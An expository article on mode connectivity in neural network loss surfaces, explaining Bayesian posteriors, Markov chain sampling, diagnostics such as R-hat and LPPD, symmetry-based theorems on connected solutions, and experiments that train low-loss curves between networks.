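# Mode connectivity in neural network posteriors and its use in Bayesian sampling

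## Posteriors, modes and sampling in neural networks

Mode connectivity is a property of neural network loss surfaces. Two training runs of the same network from different random starts end at different weights, usually far apart. In many cases, a curved path connects them along which the training loss stays nearly as low as at the ends. Two research groups reported such paths in 2018.

Mode connectivity matters for Bayesian neural networks, in which the weights have a probability distribution instead of a single best value. Predictions from such a network average over many plausible weight settings. Sampling these settings is hard, partly because they seem to lie in separate clumps. If low-loss paths join the clumps, a sampling algorithm might move along the paths, or a method that needs less computation might sample only near them.

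### The loss as a posterior density

Let the vector $w$ hold all the weights and biases of a network, $d$ numbers in total. For an input $x$ the network gives a probability distribution over the output $y$: class probabilities for an image classifier, say, or the mean and spread of a bell curve for a regression. The likelihood of the weights is the probability they give to the $n$ training examples $D$:

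$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

The Bayesian approach adds a prior $p(w)$, which describes the weights before any data come in. The standard choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the training data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

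The denominator is an integral over all possible weights, which nobody can compute for a network of realistic size. It does not depend on $w$, though, so most methods get by without it. Taking the negative logarithm of the rest gives an energy

$$U(w)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\text{constant}.$$

Anyone who has trained a network will recognise the right-hand side. The sum is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, and the Gaussian prior has turned into a penalty on large weights. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, write the strength of that penalty as $\lambda=1/(2\tau^2)$. Dividing by $n$, as Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, do, gives the penalised average loss $L(w)=U(w)/n$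 that optimisers minimise in practice. Up to a constant factor, then,

$$p(w\mid D)\propto \exp\bigl(-n\,L(w)\bigr).$$

Low loss means high posterior density, and the weights with the lowest loss of all are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The correspondence is exact only if the training loss is a likelihood plus a prior. Common training techniques break it, including random changes to the training images and batch normalisation, a type of layer that makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops both before sampling from a posterior.

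Small changes in the average loss have a large effect on the density because the loss is multiplied by $n$, the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, a rise of 0.001 in the average loss multiplies the density by $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$. The density can therefore fall by many orders of magnitude along a curve that looks flat on a plot of the loss.

The probability of a region, however, is its density times its volume, and volume matters a great deal in high dimensions. If a posterior over 100,000 weights were exactly Gaussian, a typical draw would have an energy about 50,000 above the minimum, with a standard deviation of roughly 220 across draws. A rise of 50 is small by comparison. Real posteriors are not Gaussian, but Izmailov and colleagues likewise report that their posterior draws have higher training loss than the weights found by ordinary training. A sampler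 may therefore hardly ever visit the settings along a path between two optimised networks, even when it explores the surrounding region well.

### Modes, paths and barriers

In statistics, a mode is a local peak of a density. The literature on mode connectivity uses the word more loosely, for any trained weight setting with low loss, whether or not it is an isolated peak. A low-loss path between modes $w_A$ and $w_B$ is a continuous curve $\gamma(t)$, with $\gamma(0)=w_A$ and $\gamma(1)=w_B$, along which the loss stays close to its value at the ends. The loss barrier on a path is the amount the loss rises along it, measured for instance as the highest loss on the path minus the higher of the two end values.

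Two toy losses with just two weights show how much depends on the path. Take first

$$L(w_1,w_2)=(w_1^2+w_2^2-1)^2,$$

which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$ goes through the origin, where the loss is 1, so the barrier on that line is 1. On the half circle between the same points it is zero. Now take

$$L(w_1,w_2)=(w_1^2-1)^2+w_2^2.$$

It has the same two minima and the same loss along the straight line between them, but every continuous path from one to the other crosses $w_1=0$, where the loss is at least 1.

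A high barrier on a straight line is therefore weak evidence that two modes are separate. A single low-loss path proves that they are connected, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. Linear mode connectivity means that the loss stays low along the straight line between two modes. This occurs in real networks. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites the observation that runs end in linearly connected modes if they share training up to some early point and then differ only in data order and random augmentation.

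A posterior with a Gaussian prior has no strictly disconnected modes, because its density is almost never exactly zero. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) therefore treat connectivity as a matter of degree that depends on the prior, the data and the sampling algorithm.

### Averaging over many solutions

A Bayesian network predicts by averaging over the posterior. The Bayesian model average for a new input $x^*$ is

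$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y^*\mid x^*,w^{(s)}),$$

where $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(S)}$ are draws from the posterior. The average runs over predictions, not over weights. If one draw gives an image a 90% chance of showing a cat and another gives it 30%, the two together give 60%. The gain can be large. On a small regression task about airfoils, Sommer and colleagues measured an error of 0.250 for a single random draw and 0.182 for the average over all draws, after they had discarded the chains that did worse than a linear model.

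Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude approximation to this integral that puts all the posterior probability on one weight setting. Modern networks are so flexible that many weight settings fit the training set about equally well but disagree on new inputs. A single trained network uses only one of these settings, so its predictions don't reflect the disagreement. The approximation would do little harm if the posterior were sharply peaked and all weights near the peak gave the same predictions.

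A common remedy is to fit a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. The Laplace approximation derives the Gaussian from the curvature of the loss, while variational methods adjust a simple distribution until it resembles the posterior. Either way, the result has one centre and cannot follow a curve. In the circular toy example, a Gaussian narrow enough to stay on the circle covers only a short arc. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls such one-mode approximations crude for this reason.

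Deep ensembles avoid the fitting by training several copies of the network on the same data, each from its own random start, and averaging their predictions. The copies generally end in different low-loss basins, so the ensemble covers several modes, though with only one point in each. It also weights every copy equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds it. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Wilson and Izmailov view ensembles more favorably because they care about estimating the integral, which can be done well without faithful draws from the posterior. The two positions are compatible, since an ensemble can predict very well while giving little information about where the posterior probability lies or whether its members are connected.

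Two networks can be far apart in weight space, the space of parameter settings, and still be the same point in function space, the space of the predictions those settings produce. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Averaging the predictions of such networks gains nothing. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that weights from a single training run often differed considerably but gave similar predictions, whereas networks trained from separate random starts gave clearly different ones. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how much a second solution adds to the average.

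### How a Markov chain samples, and how it gets trapped

Markov chain Monte Carlo is the standard way to obtain draws from a density that one can evaluate only up to a constant. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Start at some weights $w$.
2. Propose a small random move to $w'$ and compute the change in energy, $U(w')-U(w)$.
3. If the energy falls, accept the move. If it rises, accept with probability $\exp(-[U(w')-U(w)])$, and otherwise stay put. A rise of 2 gets through about 14% of the time.
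4. Record the current position, whether or not it has changed, and go back to step 2.

The unknown $p(D)$ cancels because the chain depends only on differences in energy. In the long run, the share of time the chain spends in any region equals that region's posterior probability. The early positions still depend on the starting point, so practitioners discard them as a warm-up. Later positions resemble their neighbours, so a thousand of them may hold no more information than a few dozen independent draws. Mixing refers to how fast a chain moves through the whole distribution and loses its dependence on where it began.

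The long-run guarantee also explains why separated peaks are hard to sample. A chain that moves in small steps must cross the region between two peaks to get from one to the other, and it visits that region only in proportion to its low probability. In the second toy example with $n=100$, the density on the ridge is $e^{-100}$ times that at the minima, or about $4\times10^{-44}$, so a chain that starts on one side will stay there for any number of steps that a computer could carry out. Longer jumps might clear the ridge in two dimensions, but with a hundred thousand weights, nearly every long random jump lands on a useless network, and the chain rejects it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method behind the most thorough experiments on network posteriors, uses the gradient of the loss to make long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance, but wide regions of low probability obstruct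 it too.

A chain may start at poor weights and never reach good ones, or it may settle in one good region and never leave it. A warm start, which begins the chain from an already trained network, fixes only the first problem. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) start each of several chains from its own trained network, so that the ensemble provides the variety and each chain explores only its own surroundings. This procedure can work well even if no chain ever moves between modes, so good results from it do not prove that the modes are connected.

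### Two yardsticks: R-hat and LPPD

Nothing within a trapped chain reveals that it is trapped, since its draws look perfectly stable. The usual check is to run several chains from different starts and compare them. Pick one number to follow, such as a single weight or the predicted probability for one test image. Let $W$ be its variance within a chain, averaged over the chains, and let $V$ be the variance of the chain means. With $S$ draws per chain,

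$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{S-1}{S}W+V}{W}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{1+\frac{V}{W}}.$$

If the chains agree, $V$ is tiny and R-hat is close to 1. If the within-chain variance $W$ is 1 and the variance of the chain means $V$ is 0.21, R-hat is about $\sqrt{1.21}$, or 1.1, which was long the accepted upper limit. Statisticians now often use a limit of 1.01, which restricts $V$ to about 2% of $W$.

Published values are not always comparable. Izmailov and colleagues use an older formula that omits the square root and corrects for the number of chains. For three long chains with the variances just given, this formula gives 1.28 instead of 1.1, so a limit of 1.1 is considerably stricter in their work.

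R-hat also depends on the quantity it is computed for. If two chains sit in copies of the same solution that have different weights but compute the same function, R-hat is large for individual weights and near 1 for predictions. The failure to mix between the copies does not affect predictions. A value near 1 can also mislead, because R-hat only compares the chains with one another and cannot detect a region that all of them miss.

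The other yardstick measures the predictions themselves. The log pointwise predictive density, or LPPD, is the average log probability that the model average gives to the true answers on held-out data. For $K$ chains of $S$ draws each and $m$ test examples,

$$\text{LPPD}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\left(\frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y_j^*\mid x_j^*,w^{(k,s)})\right).$$

A higher log-likelihood is better. Its maximum is zero in classification, but it can be positive in regression, where the model gives densities. Confident mistakes lower it sharply. Because the logarithm is taken after averaging, good predictions from some draws can offset poor predictions from others when the draws vary. Suppose two draws give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their individual log probabilities average −1.20, while the model average gives the label a probability of 0.5 and scores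 −0.69.

### Four questions for the evidence

Whether mode connectivity is useful for Bayesian sampling depends on four questions, and a positive answer to one does not imply a positive answer to the next.

1. **Does a low-loss path exist?** For a given pair of trained networks, one successful search settles it.
2. **Does posterior probability lie along the path?** A curve has no volume, so the answer depends on how wide the low-loss region around it is, and on how that width changes from the ends to the middle.
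3. **Can a sampler travel it?** This depends on the algorithm and the computing budget as well as on the posterior. If a sampler cannot get through, the modes are disconnected for practical purposes, whatever the theory promises.
4. **Does travelling it improve predictions?** The path may lead only to networks that make the same predictions. Even good sampling need not pay off: Wenzel and colleagues found that posterior averages for an image classifier predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, a result that Izmailov and colleagues later traced largely to the random alteration of training images.

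## What theory says about connected solutions

A network's architecture partly determines whether low-loss paths exist, regardless of the data. Many weight settings compute the same function, so every good solution has a huge number of copies that fit the data equally well. Most of these copies are separate from one another, but some form continuous curves. The main theorems on mode connectivity describe how spare neurons create low-loss paths between the separate copies and, in wide enough networks, between solutions that compute different functions.

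### Different weights, same function

Sommer and colleagues call two weight settings equioutput if the network computes the same output from both for every possible input. Agreement on the training examples alone is not enough. The neuron swaps mentioned earlier are the simplest case. Let $z$ be the vector that enters the layer, $W$ the layer's weight matrix, $V$ the weight matrix of the next layer and $\phi$ the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the rows of $W$, and its transpose reorders the columns of $V$ to match:

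$$V P^{\top}\phi(PWz)=V P^{\top}P\,\phi(Wz)=V\phi(Wz).$$

In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) describes these permutations as a major reason modes appear isolated. Experimenters therefore often match the neurons of two networks before interpolating between them.

If the activation function is tanh, sign flips create further copies. Because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights all at once leaves the output unchanged. A single layer of 16 tanh neurons has $16!$ orderings and $2^{16}$ combinations of signs, so almost every weight setting belongs to a family of

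$$16!\times 2^{16}\approx 1.4\times10^{18}$$

equioutput settings. (Degenerate settings, such as those with two identical neurons, have fewer distinct copies.) The counts for separate layers multiply, so three such layers give about $2.6\times10^{54}$. For one layer of 128 tanh neurons, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, put the number at $1.31\times10^{254}$.

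ReLU, the activation function $\max(0,z)$, lacks this sign symmetry but allows rescaling, because $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for any $c>0$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Since $c$ can vary smoothly, these equivalent weight settings form a continuous curve.

Permutations and sign flips are discrete symmetries that turn one mode into many without providing a path between them. Rescaling, a continuous symmetry, instead stretches a single solution into a connected family. It cannot join the discrete copies, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a weight's sign or swaps two neurons.

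Permutations and sign flips also differ from rescaling under a Gaussian prior. They leave the sum of squared weights unchanged, so all the copies they produce have the same posterior density, whereas rescaling changes the sum. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights and bias have norm $a$ and its outgoing weights have norm $b$. Multiplying the former by $c$ and dividing the latter by $c$ makes the penalty proportional to $c^2a^2+b^2/c^2$, which is smallest when the two rescaled norms are equal. The posterior density therefore peaks at that point on the curve, even though the likelihood is constant along it.

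Wiese and colleagues prove that a sampler can ignore all but one of the discrete copies of each solution if the prior is unchanged by these symmetries. Integrating over one representative of each family then gives the full Bayesian model average, up to a negligible set of degenerate weights. The very large number of modes is therefore a poor measure of how hard prediction is, because a sampler only needs to reach the solutions that compute different functions, and nobody can count those from the architecture alone.

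### The smallest case

Both kinds of symmetry appear in a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, which predicts $w_1w_2x$. Suppose the data consist of a single example with $x=y=1$. Every pair of weights with $w_1w_2=1$ fits it perfectly. These pairs form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Rescaling moves the weights along a branch, and a sign flip moves them to the other branch. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same loss, $(1-w_1w_2)^2$, as its simplest example of a non-convex network problem.

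To get a posterior, let the noise in $y$ have variance $s^2$ and give each weight a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2>s^2$. Up to a constant, the energy is

$$U(w_1,w_2)=\frac{(1-w_1w_2)^2}{2s^2}+\frac{w_1^2+w_2^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

For a given positive product $p=w_1w_2$, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, and the energy is then $(1-p)^2/(2s^2)+p/\tau^2$. This energy is lowest at $p=1-s^2/\tau^2$, so the posterior has two peaks, at $w_1=w_2=\pm\sqrt{1-s^2/\tau^2}$.

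Every continuous route from one peak to the other crosses an axis, because both weights have to change sign. On an axis the network predicts zero, and the energy is at least $1/(2s^2)$, a value that it reaches only at the origin. The best route goes through the origin, and along it the log posterior drops by

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\left(1-\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}\right)^2.$$

With $\tau=1$ and $s=0.5$, the drop is 1.1, so the density at the origin is about a third of its peak value and even a simple Markov chain would cross between the modes often. With $s=0.1$, the drop is 49, and the density at the origin is about $5\times10^{-22}$ times the peak. More data separate the modes just as less noise does, even though the network and its symmetries stay the same. Twenty-five identical examples with $s=0.5$ give the same posterior as one example with $s=0.1$.

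A tight prior brings the modes together again but makes the fit worse. With $s=0.1$, shrinking the prior variance from 1 to 0.02 reduces the drop from 49 to 12.5. The two peaks merge at the origin once the prior variance is no larger than the noise variance, 0.01. The most probable weights predict 0.5 for a target of 1 when the prior variance is 0.02, and they predict 0 after the peaks merge.

Sommer and colleagues plot the log posterior of one-neuron networks like this one for several activation functions and prior widths. In some plots, the prior connects regions that look disconnected if one considers only the best-fitting weights. In others, it favours weights that fit badly, which would make poor starting points for a chain. They suggest that a prior can merge modes in this way, but they still found separate modes in larger networks across a range of prior variances.

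The same example shows that equal posterior density does not imply equal functions. Sommer and colleagues state that two weight settings with the same prior density are equioutput if and only if they have the same posterior density. Equioutput weights do have the same likelihood, so equal prior densities give them equal posterior densities. But the converse fails for $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ and $(2,0)$. Both have a squared norm of 4, so their prior densities are equal. The first pair predicts 2 and the second predicts 0, both wrong by 1, so their likelihoods are also equal. They therefore have the same posterior density but give different functions. A sampler that follows a path of constant posterior density may thus pass through many different functions.

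Adding a second hidden neuron connects the two isolated peaks. The two incoming weights now form a vector $u$ and the two outgoing weights a vector $v$, and the network predicts $(u\cdot v)x$. The best weights have $u=v$ with squared length $1-s^2/\tau^2$. Rotating both vectors by the same angle changes neither the prediction nor the penalty, and half a turn takes $(u,v)$ to $(-u,-v)$. Both peaks therefore lie on a ring of equal posterior density, and the drop between them falls from 49 to zero.

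This is a special case of a theorem in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016). The paper shows that a linear network with two weight matrices and a squared-weight penalty has no barriers if the hidden layer is wider than the smaller of the input and the output. The one-neuron network narrowly fails this condition. Unusually, the theorem covers the penalty that comes from a Gaussian prior, but the argument depends on linearity, because rotating the hidden neurons of a tanh or ReLU network generally changes its function.

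### One spare neuron joins the copies

Nonlinear networks with only as many neurons as they need can have loss barriers between solutions that differ only in the order of their neurons. Freeman and Bruna give an example with two hidden ReLU neurons and data from two clusters, in which the network needs one neuron for each cluster. Swapping the neurons leaves the function unchanged, but on any path between the two arrangements, the neurons' incoming weight vectors must at some point lie along the same line. The expected squared error there is at least 1/2, while at the ends of the path it can be arbitrarily small if the clusters are tight enough.

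*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) considers a network that is just wide enough to reach zero loss and can do so in only one way, apart from reordering its neurons. The zero-loss weights of this network are isolated points. The paper proves that adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins all of these points into one connected set of zero loss.

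The proof relies on a short path that moves a neuron's function to another position in the layer. Suppose the working neuron has incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weights $a$, and the spare neuron has incoming weights $u'$ and outgoing weights of zero.

1. Move the spare neuron's incoming weights from $u'$ to $u$. Its outgoing weights are zero, so the network's output does not change.
2. Shift the outgoing weights across, with $(1-t)a$ on the original neuron and $ta$ on the spare one, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Both neurons now have the same activation, so their total contribution stays the same.
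3. The original neuron now has outgoing weights of zero. Move its incoming weights to $u'$.

Two working neurons can swap places through a spare position without changing the network's function at any point. The first neuron moves into the spare position, the second moves into the first's original place, and the first then moves into the second's original place. Repeated swaps produce every possible ordering of the neurons.

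A small variation of the path joins the sign-flipped copies of a tanh neuron. The spare neuron takes incoming weights $-u$, and its outgoing weights change gradually to $-a$. In a layer that has 17 tanh neurons but needs only 16, these paths can therefore connect all $1.4\times10^{18}$ copies of the 16-neuron solution without raising the loss.

Şimşek and colleagues also describe the shape of the connected set. For example, if a network with one hidden layer has four neurons but needs only three, the set consists of 60 flat pieces. In 24 of them, one neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, and in the other 36, two neurons have the same incoming weights. Their theorem assumes a smooth activation function and excludes ReLU, whose rescaling symmetry adds directions to the set. The three moves above work for ReLU too, so a third neuron would remove the barrier between the swapped copies in Freeman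 and Bruna's example.

The connected set can still be hard to find. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on data generated by a network with four hidden neurons. Networks with five neurons reached a global minimum from only a fraction of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 neurons did so consistently. The researchers link the difference to saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the loss can still fall in some direction. When a network has only a few extra neurons, the flat pieces made up of symmetry-related saddle points greatly outnumber those that make up the global minimum, but this balance reverses when there are many extra neurons.

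### Joining solutions that compute different functions

Joining solutions from separate training runs, which usually differ in function too, takes more spare capacity.

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, base their explanation on dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. They call a solution $\varepsilon$-dropout stable if, starting from any hidden layer, one can remove at least half the neurons in that layer and in each hidden layer above it, rescale the remaining ones if needed, and raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon$. This only has to work for one choice of neurons, so the condition is much weaker than tolerating random removals. For ReLU networks and any loss that is convex in the network's output, they prove that a path joins any two $\varepsilon$-dropout stable solutions,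 and that the loss along it exceeds the higher of the two end values by at most $\varepsilon$.

In a network with one hidden layer, a path from network A to network B can be built from straight segments. The first segment changes only A's outgoing weights, until half the neurons have outgoing weights of zero and no longer affect the output. The loss is convex in the outgoing weights, so it cannot rise above the higher of its values at the two ends of the segment. The incoming weights of the unused neurons can then change freely, so they are copied from neurons that are sufficient for network B. Another straight segment shifts the outgoing weights from A's neurons to B's. A's neurons are now unused, which leaves room to restore the rest of B and, if necessary, to reorder the neurons. Deeper networks need a longer sequence of the same steps, and the number of segments grows in proportion to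 depth.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also show that a stronger property, noise stability, reduces the path to ten segments at any depth. In a noise-stable network, small disturbances inside the hidden layers have little effect on the output. The researchers report that trained networks come close to having this property. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) applies the link between dropout stability and connectivity to the solutions that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, finds in very wide networks.

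These results explain why trained networks might be connected, but they don't cover every good weight setting. Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a two-layer network with more neurons than it needs in which some optimal solutions have no low-loss path between them. This gap matters for sampling because a posterior includes weights that no training run would find.

Results that cover all weights require much greater width. They concern sublevel sets, where the set at height $\alpha$ contains every weight setting with loss at most $\alpha$. If all sublevel sets are connected, any two weight settings are joined by a path on which the loss never rises above the higher of the two endpoint losses, so there are no barriers. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves this for fully connected networks whose first hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are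 training examples and whose later layers become steadily narrower. The proof covers any convex loss and activation functions such as leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs. For ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer must meet the first layer's width requirement.

The extra width lets the first layer change while the later layers compensate exactly, keeping the training outputs fixed. Once the two networks have the same first layer, the proof matches the remaining layers and then moves the training outputs in a straight line towards a common, better set of outputs. The loss is convex in the outputs, so it does not rise along this line.

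Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowers the requirement to one wide layer with $N+1$ neurons for $N$ training examples. With only $N$ neurons, a two-layer network can have disconnected sublevel sets. The earlier paper showed that $N$ neurons are enough to rule out bad valleys, meaning separate low regions in which the loss cannot get arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. That is enough for an optimiser, which can approach the lowest loss within any valley. A sampler also has to move between valleys, so the extra neuron can matter.

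Even the improved theorem requires a layer of 50,001 neurons for 50,000 training examples. Ordinary networks are far narrower, and Nguyen notes that the 2019 results do not directly apply to the image classifiers in which researchers had found low-loss paths.

Freeman and Bruna's main theorem shows that good solutions are approximately connected in a network with one hidden ReLU layer of $m$ neurons. Any two are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of the two endpoint losses and a threshold $\varepsilon$. The threshold shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs. Halving the threshold requires $2^k$ times as many neurons, or about a thousand times as many for ten inputs. The theorem applies to the expected loss over the data distribution, whereas the posterior depends on the training loss. Freeman and Bruna say that their analysis would need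 to be re-examined for the training loss when the neurons outnumber the training examples.

### What a Gaussian prior changes

Nearly all of these theorems concern the likelihood and leave out the prior. Şimşek and colleagues, Kuditipudi and colleagues and both of Nguyen's papers use a loss with no weight penalty. Freeman and Bruna's theorem for ReLU networks limits the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector and penalises the absolute size of the outgoing weights, which corresponds to a Laplace prior on the outgoing weights. They suspect that this form is an artefact of their proof and that other penalties would give similar results. Their only theorem for the squared penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, is for linear networks with two weight matrices.

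One can still work out how much the missing term might cost. Suppose that a theorem gives a path $\gamma$ from $w_A$ to $w_B$ on which the average negative log-likelihood rises by at most $\varepsilon$ above the higher end. Adding the Gaussian penalty to the energy gives

$$U(\gamma(t))-\max\{U(w_A),U(w_B)\}\;\le\; n\varepsilon+\frac{\lVert\gamma(t)\rVert^2-\min\{\lVert w_A\rVert^2,\lVert w_B\rVert^2\}}{2\tau^2}.$$

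The theorems bound the first term, which is zero in the exact results of Nguyen and of Şimşek and colleagues, but they don't bound the second. A path may pass through very large weights that fit the data well but have almost no prior density.

Under the conditions of Nguyen's 2019 theorem for leaky ReLU networks, every connected piece of a set of equal loss extends to infinity. For a classifier with a Gaussian prior, however, sets of equal posterior energy are bounded, because the negative log-likelihood is never below zero and the prior's penalty on large weights eventually exceeds any fixed energy. The proofs move weights without regard to their size, so they do not carry over to the posterior unchanged.

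The energy rise along the spare-neuron path is easy to calculate when all the spare neuron's weights start at zero. The likelihood stays constant, and the energy is highest when the spare neuron has copied the incoming weights $u$ but has not yet taken over any of the outgoing weights. The rise at that point is $\lVert u\rVert^2/(2\tau^2)$, which is 5 for ten incoming weights of size $\tau$ and 500 for a thousand. Unlike the barrier in the two-weight example, it does not grow with the number of training examples if the weights stay the same size. A typical posterior draw may already have most of this energy, because the data do not constrain the incoming weights of a silent neuron and the prior lets them spread out. The sampler then has little energy to climb, but it still has to find the direction of $u$ among all the others.

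## Experiments that search for low-loss paths

Most theorems on connected solutions assume networks far wider than those in common use, so the evidence for ordinary networks comes from experiments. Researchers train two networks, hold their weights fixed as endpoints and search for a low-loss path between them. Of the two searches published in 2018, one used trainable curves and the other used a method from chemistry. Later work tried straight paths between networks with matched neurons, and paths that change a few layers at a time.

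Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has the same number in a hundred classes. On CIFAR-10, an untrained classifier has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3 and gets about 90% of test images wrong. Trained deep networks typically have a training loss below 0.05 and a test error between 4% and 9%.

### Training a curve between two networks

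Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, choose a simple family of curves from $w_A$ to $w_B$ with one adjustable point $\theta$. This point is itself a full set of network weights. In the simplest family, two straight segments meet at a bend:

$$\gamma_\theta(t)=\begin{cases}2\left[t\,\theta+(0.5-t)\,w_A\right], & 0\le t\le 0.5,\\[2pt] 2\left[(t-0.5)\,w_B+(1-t)\,\theta\right], & 0.5\le t\le 1.\end{cases}$$

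The other family is the quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth arc that $\theta$ pulls towards itself:

$$\gamma_\theta(t)=(1-t)^2w_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_B.$$

The aim is to find the $\theta$ that minimises the average loss along the curve,

$$\ell(\theta)=\int_0^1 L(\gamma_\theta(t))\,dt.$$

The search works like this:

1. Train two networks from different random starts and fix their weights as $w_A$ and $w_B$. Start $\theta$ halfway between them.
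2. Pick a random $t$ between 0 and 1 and compute the weights $\gamma_\theta(t)$.
3. Run a batch of training examples through the network with those weights, and compute the gradient of the loss as in ordinary training.
4. Move $\theta$ against that gradient, in proportion to its influence on the chosen point. The factor is $2t(1-t)$ for the Bézier curve and the smaller of $2t$ and $2(1-t)$ for the bent line.
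5. Return to step 2 until the loss stops improving.

Because $t$ is random, each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\ell$. The method is therefore ordinary stochastic gradient descent on one extra set of weights, and a pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in normal training.

The table gives the highest test error that Garipov and colleagues measured on each kind of path, in per cent.

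| Network and data | Endpoints | Straight line | Bézier curve | One bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

Along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the training loss rises from 0.04 at the ends to 2.57, where the classifier does no better than guessing. Along the bent line, the loss never exceeds 0.045. These losses include a penalty on squared weights, so the search accounts for the Gaussian prior that most of the theorems omit.

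The Wide ResNet is an exception. Its bent path has a maximum training loss of 0.037, close to the endpoint value, and every network checked along it classifies all the training images correctly. Yet the test error more than doubles at the worst point on the path. The posterior density depends only on the training data and the prior, so a path can keep a high density while passing through networks that predict much worse.

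More than one low-loss path can connect the same two networks. Garipov and colleagues ran the search twice between two VGG-16 networks, starting from the same midpoint but with different random seeds. The two bends ended up 29.6 apart in weight space, while the endpoints were 50 apart.

### Different functions along the path

A path on which accuracy stays constant is easy to build, so it is weak evidence that a low-loss path exists. Garipov and colleagues describe a constant-accuracy path for ReLU networks without batch normalisation. They shrink the weights of one network to zero, adjusting the biases to match, and then grow them into the weights of the other. Shrinking multiplies all the class scores by the same factor, so the predicted class doesn't change until the weights reach zero. But the training loss rises substantially along this path.

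Garipov et al. tested whether their trained curves contain different functions by averaging the predictions of one endpoint with those of a second network further along the curve. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the error of this pair began to fall when the second network was about 10% of the way along. From 40% onwards, the pair did as well as an ensemble of the two endpoints. The curve therefore reaches functions different enough to improve an ensemble well before it reaches the other mode.

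An ensemble of 50 evenly spaced networks from a bent path had a test error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% for an ensemble of the two endpoints. An ensemble of three independently trained networks also reached 21.0%. Networks near the middle of each straight segment were overconfident, and correcting for this lowered the error of the path ensemble to 20.7%. For this pair of modes at least, including networks from along the path improved predictions. However, the ensemble gives equal weight to evenly spaced points, so it is not a Bayesian model average.

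In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) tested whether both networks must be trained the same way. They trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change, such as the Adam optimiser, batches of 4,000 images instead of 100, a much weaker weight penalty or larger initial weights. They found a high-accuracy curve from the reference network to every variant. They also connected networks from different stages of one training run and found that some points on the curve had a lower training loss than the endpoints but generalised less well. The bend can overfit because it is trained on the same data as the networks.

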